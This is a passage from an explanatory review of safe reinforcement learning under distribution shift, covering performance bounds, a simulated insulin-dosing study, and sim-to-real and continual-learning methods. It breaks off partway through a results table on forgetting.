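Suppose the same policy runs in a training environment and a slightly different deployment environment, and that in every state the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any event. If ε = 0.001, we can draw the random outcomes of the two runs jointly so that, whenever both runs are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.999.

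After t steps, the probability that the robots have separated is at most tε. Once they have, their costs can differ by at most c_max per step, where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

|J_c(deployment) − J_c(training)| ≤ Σ γ^t · tε · c_max = γ · ε · c_max / (1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a difference that affects one step in a thousand can change the expected discounted cost by up to 9.9, which is about 40% of a limit of 25.

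Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. It overestimates the effect of large shifts because tε keeps growing, while the probability that the robots have separated cannot exceed 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaces tε with 1 − (1 − ε)^t and proves that the resulting bound is the best possible. The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99, where the highest possible cost is 100.

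| Difference per step (ε) | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The worst case is a hazard that the robot cannot leave. Suppose the robot never touches a hazard in training, but in deployment it has a 0.1% chance at each step of sliding into such a hazard. Its expected cost rises from 0 to 9.0. If it could drive off the hazard after one step, the cost would rise to only about 0.1. The harm from a given ε therefore depends on whether the robot can recover.

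A shift in starting states matters much less by this measure because it happens only once per run. If the starting distributions differ by 0.001, the expected cost changes by at most 0.1. A longer run can be more dangerous without any change in the dynamics. A robot with a 1% chance of a collision each hour has almost an 8% chance of at least one over eight hours.

If sensor errors change the probabilities of the policy's actions by at most ε = 0.001, the expected cost can rise by up to 10. This is slightly more than 9.9 because the cost of the action itself may also change. But if a policy switches abruptly between actions, a tiny sensor error may make it turn right instead of left, and then ε is 1 in that state.

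Total variation is also a weak measure of physical change because it ignores how close two states are. If a robot moved exactly 10 centimetres per step in training and moves exactly 9.9 in deployment, the two environments never produce the same next state. Then ε is 1 and the bound is uninformative, although the robot may still be safe.

The alternative is to measure the change in the physical conditions themselves. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this kind. If a policy has a violation probability of α under its original conditions, and the conditions change by an amount δ, the new probability is at most

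α + Lδ,

where L measures how sensitive safety is to the change. The bound assumes that the transition probabilities and the costs change gradually with the conditions.

Physical systems often have thresholds at which a small change in conditions causes a large change in safety. The braking robot from earlier sections needs 2 metres to stop. Suppose its policy starts braking 2.5 metres from an obstacle. The brakes can lose up to 20% of their force without affecting safety, but if they lose any more, the robot hits every obstacle. L would have to be enormous to account for such an abrupt change, and tests with slightly worn brakes would not reveal the threshold.

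### Why trained policies have no slack

A policy with a cost of 10 and a limit of 25 would stay within the limit after a rise of 9.9, but constrained training tends to push the cost up to the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. The proof assumes that the robot can mix policies, as in the coin toss between two routes.

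The two-route robot shows why. If it takes the short route on 40% of its runs, it averages 20 hazard steps and earns 7.6 points. At 50%, it reaches the limit of 25 hazard steps and earns 8 points. Training pushes the robot to this limit because taking the short route more often earns more reward. If worn tyres then increase the short route's hazard steps from 50 to 55, the average rises to 27.5 and the robot exceeds its limit.

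An engineer can leave a safety margin by training with a lower limit. To stay within the original limit after that 10% rise, the robot must take the short route on no more than 45% of its runs, which lowers its reward by about 0.2 points. To stay within it after the hazard steps double, the robot must take the short route on no more than 25% of runs and lose one point. The lost reward depends on the size of the shift, which the engineer has to guess before deployment.

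A limit of zero does not leave a margin for error either, because the shortest path that avoids every hazard runs along the hazards' edges. A robot that follows this path perfectly in training can touch a hazard in deployment if it slips by a centimetre.

### Eight algorithms and nine new patients

The most detailed measurements of how much safety is lost under distribution shift come from simulated diabetes care. An insulin dose that suits one person can be dangerous for another. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can quickly become an emergency, and too little leaves glucose high.

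In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator with 30 virtual patients, divided equally among children, adolescents and adults. They simulated type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes, a policy could recommend an extra insulin dose or a meal. The policy received 14 numbers, including the glucose reading and the amount of insulin still active, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin.

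In each of nine groups, defined by age and diabetes type, the researchers trained each of eight constrained algorithms on a single patient. Training lasted five million steps, equivalent to about 48 years with that patient. They tested the policies on the other nine patients in the group without further training. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). They also calculated a risk index that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose.

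| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | New patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
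| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues treat a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as safe. Seven algorithms met both standards on the training patient, but none met either standard on the new patients. Time in range for these seven fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. PCPO did badly on all patients, including the one it was trained on, so its small improvement on the new patients reflects failed training rather than an ability to adapt.

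Changing the patient affected safety more than the choice of algorithm did. The seven successful algorithms were within 6.6 points of each other on the training patient and within 3.6 on the new patients. The study used only three random seeds, so small differences between algorithms mean little, but all seven were less safe on the new patients.

The tests also ran for seven days, whereas each training episode lasted one day. The loss in the table still seems to come from the change of patient rather than from the longer run, because Kwon and colleagues mention in an appendix that they evaluated the training patients over seven days too. They do not report how the policies did on the training patients over a single day, which would show the effect of longer operation.

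The researchers also trained no policies on the nine new patients, so we don't know how well a policy could have done for them. If the training patients happened to be easier to treat, part of the 10-point loss would be due to the difficulty of the new cases. They trained on one patient per group because data on individual patients are scarce. This is a severe test, and a developer with records from hundreds of patients might see a smaller loss.

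The results show worse clinical outcomes but don't directly measure violations of the training constraint. The algorithms had a limit of 100 on a cost that combined high, low and rapidly changing glucose. The researchers checked that this cost tracked the risk index, but they don't report how often the policies exceeded the limit on new patients.

### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that forecasts how each recommendation would affect the patient's glucose over the next two hours. The forecasting model contains several learned patterns of how glucose responds to food and insulin. For a new patient, it finds the mixture of patterns that best fits their recent readings, using one calculation and no retraining.

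The shield checks the policy's most likely insulin doses in combination with every possible meal size. If the glucose forecast for a combination falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that combination less likely. At its weakest setting, it divides the odds of an unsafe choice by about 150, so unsafe choices are rare but still possible. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and requires a snack.

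The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the shield added on new patients.

| Group | Average of eight algorithms | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | +4.5 | +4.7 | +8.1 | −0.2 (CUP) |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 | +13.5 | +14.2 | +2.0 (PCPO) |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 | +5.2 | +4.5 | +0.7 (TRPO-Lagrangian) |

The gains of 13.5 and 14.2 points emphasised in the paper's abstract are the two largest of the 24. For patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable under three algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian. Kwon and colleagues think this is because the rescue snacks raise glucose suddenly. The shield could do little for PCPO because it chooses among the doses the policy already favours.

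The simulated patients in these tests followed every recommendation that the simulator's safety rules accepted. In a further test that combined the three groups, the shield added 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. These gains are smaller than one would expect from the table, even though the researchers chose the best-performing shield strength for each algorithm. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still added 3.6 and 5.0 points, although overall control was worse.

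A shield with fixed rules made the risk index worse in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. The shield blocked insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, triggered a snack below 70, and forced an insulin dose above 250 if little insulin was active. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0% to 14.2% and time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. A large insulin dose could push glucose too low, triggering a snack that pushed it too high again.

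The forecasting shield's theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the two hours. If the lowest forecast is at least 80 mg/dL, the true level then stays at or above 70 mg/dL with at least the same probability. The proof simply subtracts the 10 mg/dL error limit from the forecast, so the guarantee depends on that limit holding, and forecast errors for a new patient can exceed it.

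The study's figures suggest that the safety margin is too small for some groups of unseen patients. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on separate days of simulated data. In another test, on unseen patients, the average error exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups. It was 8.1 for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump, 12.8 for adults with type 1 and 30.0 for children with type 1. The theorem requires the *largest* overestimate in two hours to stay within 10 almost every time, which is implausible for a group whose average error is 30. Adjusting the model to each patient reduced its error by only 1% to 10%.

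The shield can still improve outcomes without meeting the theorem's condition, and in most of these tests it did. But the guarantee is least likely to hold for the patients who differ most from the training data, and they need it most. There are gaps even when the forecasts are accurate, because the shield stops checking them while glucose is between 60 and 80 to avoid overreacting to noise. That range includes 70, the threshold for low glucose. Kwon and colleagues also warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

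### Changed bodies and faulty sensors

Robotics experiments also show that safety declines under a shift, but in less detail. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on tasks like those in Safety Gym. During training, they varied gravity, friction, mass and two other physical properties from 0.3 to 1.7 on a common scale. They then tested the policies at values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles.

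The paper compared its own shield with six existing methods, all trained with a cost limit of zero. CPO and Sauté, which tracks the remaining cost budget, kept costs low in the new conditions but lost reward. The other four did not balance reward and safety consistently. All six received the true physical values as inputs, so knowing the friction was not enough for a policy that had never trained at that friction. Because the physics and the number of obstacles changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the decline each caused.

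*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that separates sensing errors from errors in how the machine carries out the policy's commands. The evaluator varies the noise added to observations and actions independently and runs many episodes at each combination of noise levels. An episode counts as a failure if the policy exceeds its safety budget or does not complete its task, so a policy cannot look safe by ending the episode early. The test needs no access to the network's weights.

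The policy passes at a given combination of noise levels if the evaluator can be confident that its failure probability is below an acceptable maximum. The passing combinations show how much noise of each kind the policy can tolerate, but not how it would handle kinds of error that the evaluator did not simulate.

Random errors in a policy's observations are usually less harmful than the worst errors of the same size. Liu, Guo and colleagues studied this in 2022, using simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that had to stay within boundaries or below a speed limit. Their constrained policies almost never broke these limits when observations were accurate. Small errors chosen to mislead the policies caused frequent violations in most tasks, usually many more than random errors did. Training with such misleading errors greatly reduced the violations but also lowered the reward.

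*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) finds that misleading observations can threaten a controller even when the attacker cannot see its internal workings, and recommends testing for this before deployment.

Liu and colleagues found that errors that led a robot to earn *more* reward were often at least as dangerous as errors chosen to raise its cost. This follows from the lack of slack, because any policy that earns more than the best safe one must, by definition, exceed the limit. In one task, a simulated car's cost rose from almost zero to more than 180 per run while its reward rose by 11%, so an operator monitoring only reward would have seen an improvement.

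## Can training in simulation secure safety in conditions it never saw?

Engineers cannot train a policy in every place where it will work, so they vary the simulator. *Domain randomisation* trains one policy across many simulators that differ in properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. The training program draws these properties at random from ranges the engineer chooses. The method is popular because a graphics chip can run all the variants in parallel and the learning algorithm stays the same.

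With a safety constraint, the usual version limits the average cost over the simulators:

E_ξ[ J_c(π, ξ) ] ≤ d,

where ξ stands for the properties of one simulator. Suppose half the simulators have dry ground and half have wet ground, and a policy has an expected cost of 10 on dry ground and 40 on wet. The average is 25, exactly at the limit, yet the policy breaks the limit whenever the ground is wet.

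Besides the flaw of averaging, training in simulation can leave a policy with no margin for error in the simulators. In their paper on a method called SPiDR, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) constructed a problem in which training produces an unsafe policy even though all the simulators are close to reality. A robot can use one of two doors, and either may lead to a busy room where it earns reward but also incurs cost. In every simulator, the left door leads there 55% of the time and the right door 50%. In reality, both figures are five percentage points higher, at 60% and 55%, and the cost limit allows 55%. Training picks the left door, which earns more and is just within the limit in simulation, and the real robot then exceeds the limit.

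Training on a wider range of simulators may not help either. In the same work, the researchers trained a simulated race car with throttle settings from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in steps to 0.1 to 0.9. The car broke its limit in the test simulator every time. The training simulators used a simplified model of the car, while the test simulator also included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, which no throttle setting could reproduce.

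### Requiring safety in the worst environment

A *robust CMDP* replaces the average with the worst case. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set U, which contains every environment that the policy must be able to handle, and looks for the policy that solves

maximise min J_r(π, P) subject to max J_c(π, P) ≤ d,

where the minimum and maximum are over all transition functions P in U.

Suppose the two-route robot's short route has 20 hazard steps on dry ground and 80 on wet ground, while the long route still has none. If the robot takes the short route on half its runs, it has the costs of 10 and 40 from the example above and earns 8 points. If U contains both kinds of ground, the robot can take the short route on at most 31% of runs. Its cost is then 25 on wet ground and about 6 on dry ground, and it earns 7.25 points. Where the ground is always dry, it could have taken the short route every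 time and earned 10 points.

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many environments, so a computer can't try them all. Most methods instead work out the worst case one step at a time. They use *rectangular* sets, which specify the permitted probabilities of the next state separately for each state, or for each state and action. Suppose a move normally has a 90% chance of leading to a state with no expected future cost and a 10% chance of leading to one with an expected future cost of 50, for an average of 5. If the set allows these probabilities to shift by five percentage points, the worst case is a 15% chance of reaching the second state, which raises the average to 7.5. Repeating this calculation at every state gives the worst-case cost of the whole run. For several common kinds of set, a formula gives the extra cost directly, so the calculation takes little more work than ordinary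 training.

Rectangular sets can also include environments that could never exist. Friction tends to be similar across a floor, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery next to each hazard and grippy everywhere else. A policy that has to handle such a floor will be more cautious than necessary.

### When no price on cost gives the right policy

The worst environment for meeting a constraint may not be the worst for reward. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state example to show why this matters. We can think of it as a robot that earns one point for each step at work and must also spend a minimum amount of time at a charging station. At each working step it may try to leave for the station, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%.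 After one step of charging it returns to work. The worst case for reward is a 75% chance of success, because the robot is then away from work more often, while the worst case for charging is a 25% chance.

This conflict can break *strong duality*, which Lagrangian methods rely on. In an ordinary CMDP where some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit, there is a penalty per unit of cost at which the best permitted policy is also one of the policies that maximize reward minus the penalty. For the original two-route robot, that penalty was 0.08, at which every mixture of the two routes scored the same.

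In the charging example there may be no such Lagrange multiplier. Let the discount factor be 0.5 and the required discounted charging time 0.1. The best permitted policy tries to leave on about 42% of its working steps and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. At the best multiplier, about 2.45 points per unit of charging, never leaving and always trying to leave both score 1.755, while the best permitted policy scores only 1.727. A Lagrangian method therefore pushes the policy towards either never leaving, which means the robot does not charge at all, or always trying to leave, which earns only 1.455 points.

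The gap is less than 2% in this example, and it disappears if the robot may make one random choice per run about how to behave. A robot that always tries to leave on 45% of its runs and never tries on the others meets the charging requirement and earns 1.755. Ma and colleagues mention a proof by other researchers that strong duality holds for a different class of policies. They also point out that a Lagrangian method could still find the best policy despite a gap, but the gap removes the standard reason for expecting this.

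Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) uses no Lagrange multiplier. It estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint separately. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a small tolerance, the next update improves that constraint. If the policy meets all its constraints, RRPO records the policy's reward as a new target, and later updates raise the reward whenever it falls too far below that target. At the end, RRPO returns the best policy that met the constraints.

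After T updates, the expected shortfall in worst-case reward is of the order of 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total-variation distance between any two environments in the set. Any constraint violation is at most a similar size. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the 1/√T term, but further training does not reduce the c term. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the wide uncertainty sets that would be most useful. Because total variation ignores how close two states are, even a tiny physical difference between environments can raise c to 1, its maximum. An earlier version of the paper omitted c, a mistake that came to light in public discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview.

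The tests were small. On a 4-by-6 grid, RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe when the ground became slippery, while CRPO, the non-robust method it builds on, took the shortest path and risked hitting obstacles. In Mountain Car with a speed limit, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO when gravity was 20% stronger. On a simulated running cheetah with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust Lagrangian method while staying within the limit.

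Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, kept the Lagrange multipliers and trained an opponent alongside the policy. In each round, the policy first improves in the current environment. The opponent then changes the transition probabilities, within the uncertainty set, to make the combination of reward and cost, weighted by the multipliers, as bad as possible. Finally, the multipliers change according to the measured costs. "Mirror descent" means each update balances improvement against distance from the previous policy.

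With exact calculations, the error in the combined objective falls as 1/T. When the method has to estimate costs from samples, the average error over training falls as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. This second result assumes that the opponent can still calculate exactly and that the uncertainty set is narrow. The permitted width shrinks by a factor of about 12,000 when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

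The proofs assume that for every environment in the set, some policy meets the limits with some margin. Bossens and Nitanda write that this implies a zero duality gap. This is true for each environment on its own, but the charging example also meets the condition and still has a gap, because reward and charging have different worst cases and a single opponent has to choose between them. The opponent makes work as unrewarding as possible when the weight on charging is below 1, and makes charging as rare as possible when the weight is above 1.

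In experiments, a practical version scored significantly higher, both on average and in the worst case, than robust versions of two other algorithms, one of them PPO-Lagrangian. The score combined reward with a penalty for violations, so a policy with a higher score may still have exceeded its limits.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation but makes the policy pay for entering situations where the simulators disagree. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

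real J_c ≤ average simulated J_c + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D.

D is the average distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality, and L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. If moving the robot by a metre changes its future cost by at most 10, and the simulator is wrong by 1 centimetre per step, then with γ = 0.99 the real cost can exceed the simulated one by up to 9.9. Unlike total variation, this measure is small when the physical error is small.

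Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement. At each training step, it gives the same state and action to n simulators with different properties and adds up the variances of their predictions for each state variable. The total, v(s, a), becomes part of the cost:

penalised cost = c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a).

Here λ is a fixed weight chosen by the engineer, not a Lagrange multiplier. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, the simulators' predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright and the action was strong, because small differences there lead to very different outcomes. The penalty steers the policy away from such states unless its expected cost is far enough below the limit to absorb the penalty.

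If the penalty is at least as large as the true gap, any policy that meets the limit on penalised cost also meets the original limit in reality. As and colleagues make several assumptions to connect the simulators' disagreement to the true gap. The expected future cost must change gradually with the state, which is false at the edge of a stairwell. Reality must be close to the mixture of simulators, and the simulators must disagree by at least a minimum amount everywhere. Without that last assumption, simulators that all made the same mistake, such as ignoring the effect of a wet floor, would agree perfectly and add no penalty.

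SPiDR stayed within the safety limits in all six simulated tasks, while both training on a single standard simulator and ordinary domain randomisation failed to do so in any of them. One of these tasks was the race car with missing tyre forces, where SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit. So the penalty can still be useful when the simulators share an error, though one example is not enough to tell how often this happens. Eight simulators per step were enough for safety in the three tasks where the researchers varied the number, and using up to 32 hardly lengthened training.

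They also ran the policies on a real remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands without bending its joints too far. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both machines, whereas SPiDR met them on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target. On the Go1, it completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an existing robust method, completed 12%, though it had trained on only one standard simulator.

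Lowering the cost limit in simulation, even to zero, did not keep the car within the original limit on the real track. This was partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the stricter limit. A lower limit also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, while SPiDR makes it more cautious where the simulators' predictions differ.

These hardware results depended on some testing on the real machines. The researchers started with a large λ and reduced it until the measured cost was close to the limit. They argue that the first run is safe if λ starts high enough, and that later runs only improve performance. But the engineer has to know how high is enough before the first run, and the theory doesn't provide a value.

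### Working out which environment it is

A robustly trained policy is cautious in every environment because it can't detect which one it is in. If the two-route robot could detect whether the ground was wet, it could take the short route on every run when the ground is dry and on 31% of runs when it is wet. It would then earn 10 points on dry ground and 7.25 on wet ground, whereas the robust policy earns 7.25 on both.

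Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained a neural network to infer the environment from experience. It receives recent transitions, meaning states, actions, next states, rewards and costs, and summarises them as a short list of numbers called a latent embedding. The policy receives this list as an extra input. After deployment the estimate improves as real data accumulate, without any retraining of the policy. The expected cost is at most

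d + L_c·ε(N).

- d is the cost limit used in training.
- N is the number of real transitions collected so far.
- ε(N) is the average distance between the estimated embedding and the correct one after N transitions.
- L_c is the most that the expected cost can change per unit of that distance.

If L_c is 20 and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the possible excess falls from 10 to 1. The robot is most at risk at the start, when it may take the short route on wet ground because it still estimates that the ground is dry. Han and Feng therefore make the policy evaluate actions by their worst predicted costs at first, and relax this as N grows. They use simulations to set the amount of caution in advance and to estimate L_c and ε(N).

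The proof assumes that the real environment lies within the range of training environments and that the policy is safe throughout that range when it has the correct embedding. The tests used 64 new simulated environments with varying degrees of shift beyond the training range. The two tasks were PointGoal2, in which a robot must reach goals among hazards, and a driving task.

| Training method | PointGoal2: cost (limit 10) | Reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Reward |
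|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent embedding | 8.86 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.92 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust to observation errors | 24.07 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| One standard simulator | 29.62 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |

All five methods had met the PointGoal2 limit in training, but only the new method met it afterwards. Without the extra caution at the start, it too exceeded the limit until it had collected enough data. SPiDR sometimes avoided costs by stopping the robot completely.

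The fourth method was trained to handle misleading observations, not changed dynamics, so its poor result is not evidence against robust CMDPs. The costs in the table are averages over environments, so individual environments could exceed the limit even when the average is below it, as in domain randomisation. The new method's average stayed below the PointGoal2 limit under mild, medium and strong shifts. All of these tests were in simulation.

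### How wide should the uncertainty set be?

Each of these methods needs someone to decide in advance what real conditions might be like. They do this by choosing the uncertainty set in a robust CMDP, the range of simulators and the penalty weight in SPiDR, and the range of training environments with latent embeddings. The table shows what happens to the two-route robot as its uncertainty set grows, assuming the short route has 250 hazard steps on ice.

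| Conditions in the set | Runs on the short route | Reward | Hazard steps if the ground is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100% | 10 | 80 |
| Dry or wet | 31% | 7.25 | 25 |
| Dry, wet or icy | 10% | 6.4 | 8 |
| All of these, and ice so bad that even the long route has 30 hazard steps | No permitted policy | – | – |

Simulation does not reveal when the set of training conditions is too small. The policy trained only for dry ground has the highest reward and meets its limit in every simulation, but it has more than three times the permitted cost on wet ground. An engineer can see signs that the set is too large, because the robot becomes very cautious or the problem has no solution. But the engineer cannot tell from the simulator whether that caution is needed. For example, the robot that earns 6.4 points is the right choice if the floor does ice over.

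Sometimes no single policy is safe in every environment in the set, even if each environment has a safe policy. For example, if a stairwell is behind the left of two identical doors in one building and behind the right in another, each building has a safe door, but no policy is safe in both.

Measurements help to choose the set. An engineer can test the robot's tyres on several surfaces and include the range of slip found, with a margin. However, this covers only the properties someone thought to measure. The race car failed because its simulators left out some forces, and widening the ranges of the properties they did include did not make up for the omission.

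### Checking each new policy on real data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) introduces *Dejavu*, a method that needs no uncertainty set because its guarantee does not depend on the simulator. It does need a baseline policy that already works safely on the real system. New candidate policies train in simulation, and Dejavu uses recorded runs of the baseline to estimate their cost on the real system before any of them controls it.

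The estimate reweights each recorded cost. If the baseline turns left in some state with probability 0.5 and the candidate would do so with probability 0.6, the costs that follow a left turn are multiplied by 1.2. The weights of successive actions multiply, so a run with a weight of 1.1 at every step has a total weight of about 117 after 50 steps. A few such runs would dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore works best when the candidate behaves much like the baseline, and training can include a penalty for differences. Dejavu also caps the weights. If a run reaches the cap, the estimated cost may be too low, so the proof assumes that no run reaches it.

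A candidate policy replaces the baseline only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the limit. It then supplies the data for judging later candidates. A bad simulator means that more candidates are rejected or that each decision needs more data, but it doesn't make approvals less reliable.

"Lifetime" refers to an unlimited sequence of these updates. If each approval had a 5% chance of error, a mistake would become likely after a few dozen. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total probability of error among all future tests, starting with shares of one half, one sixth and one twelfth, and carries over to later tests whatever a successful test leaves unused. In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe. The probability that any deployed policy had an expected cost above the limit was therefore at most 10%. Because this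 bound applies to average cost, a single run can still exceed the limit.

The experiments used three tasks with 20 random seeds each: a cheetah with a speed limit, a robot among hazards and a walk across a frozen lake. A second simulator stood in for the real environment, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu met its safety guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe. HCPI, an older method that tests candidate policies on recorded data, was safe but hardly improved on its first policy. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

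The comparison with SPiDR is not entirely even. SPiDR used no data from the "real" environment, apart from having its penalty tuned separately for each task, while Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps in two tasks and up to a million in the third. At 20 decisions per second, 10 million steps would take a physical robot almost six days of continuous operation. Tangri and Calliess identify this need for so much data as the main limitation.

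The proof also requires independent runs and a real environment that does not change. If the robot's tyres wear down, the recorded runs no longer match how it moves, and a policy that was safe when Dejavu approved it can become unsafe without being updated.

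## Can a policy stay safe when conditions keep changing after deployment?

A safety margin chosen at release eventually runs out if conditions keep getting worse. Suppose the two-route robot is trained to take the short route on 45% of runs and averages 22.5 hazard steps against a limit of 25. If tyre wear then increases its hazard steps by 1% every week, the robot exceeds its limit in the eleventh week. A wider margin would last longer but would reduce reward from the first day. Conditions can also change in other ways. Weather can cause the same rise overnight and reverse it a week later. A hospital's patients can change gradually until few of them resemble those in the training data.

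A safety limit can also become outdated when conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, chosen to suit its test conditions. That speed could be dangerously slow on a highway and dangerously fast off-road.

His survey covers 11 methods for learning safely in a changing environment and sorts them by how they adapt.

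| Type of adaptation | How it works | Typical assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Stay in states that are still familiar | The change leaves some states unaffected |
| Reactive | Update the policy as new data arrive | Conditions change slowly, or the total amount of change is known |
| Quick | Estimate the current conditions and adjust to them | Conditions change only between episodes, and the safe states are known |
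| Proactive | Forecast the next conditions | Changes follow a pattern, and the unsafe states are known |

Han and Feng's latent embeddings, from the previous section, are an example of quick adaptation. Most of the 11 methods assume that small changes in conditions have small effects, which Tomashevskiy considers unrealistic in many practical settings. Only two aim to keep every state safe, and only with high probability. Both require someone to specify what to avoid before learning starts, but a new environment may have new hazards.

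### Relearning without forgetting

In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a simulated cheetah runs normally for 200,000 steps after deployment, then the friction in its joints changes and policies that don't adapt perform poorly. One remedy is to add an adaptive controller underneath the policy, which adjusts the joint commands so that the body responds as it did before the change.

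The other remedy is to keep training the policy, but this brings back the risks of trial and error. A Lagrange multiplier that was right for new tyres is too low for worn ones, and it starts to rise only after the robot has exceeded its limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) tested a gradual handover, in which each command mixed a safe policy's action with the learner's. Violations became frequent as the safe policy's share fell on a fixed schedule, and the learner learned little from them. Keeping the safe policy in control avoided this, but in high-dimensional tasks the learner couldn't learn enough from the safe policy's data.

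A policy that adapts successfully can also forget how to behave in the old conditions, which matters if they return. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) introduces three simulated benchmarks to measure this. In two of them, a cheetah or a four-legged "ant" must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, it loses its front or back legs or gets them back. In the third, a robot arm spends two million steps each on closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the angle by which the arm tips it.

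Several of the eight methods they compared use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It adds the penalty

Σ (k/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

to the training loss. Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value at the end of an earlier task, F_i measures how strongly the old behaviour depended on it, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Coursey and colleagues proposed two safe versions. Safe EWC subtracts five points of reward for each unit of cost. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone and gives less protection to weights associated with costly behaviour.

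In the table, "forgetting" is the performance a policy loses between leaving a task and returning to it, relative to what it gained by learning the task. Lower is better, and a negative value means the policy performed better when it returned than when it left.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
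| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 56,000 |
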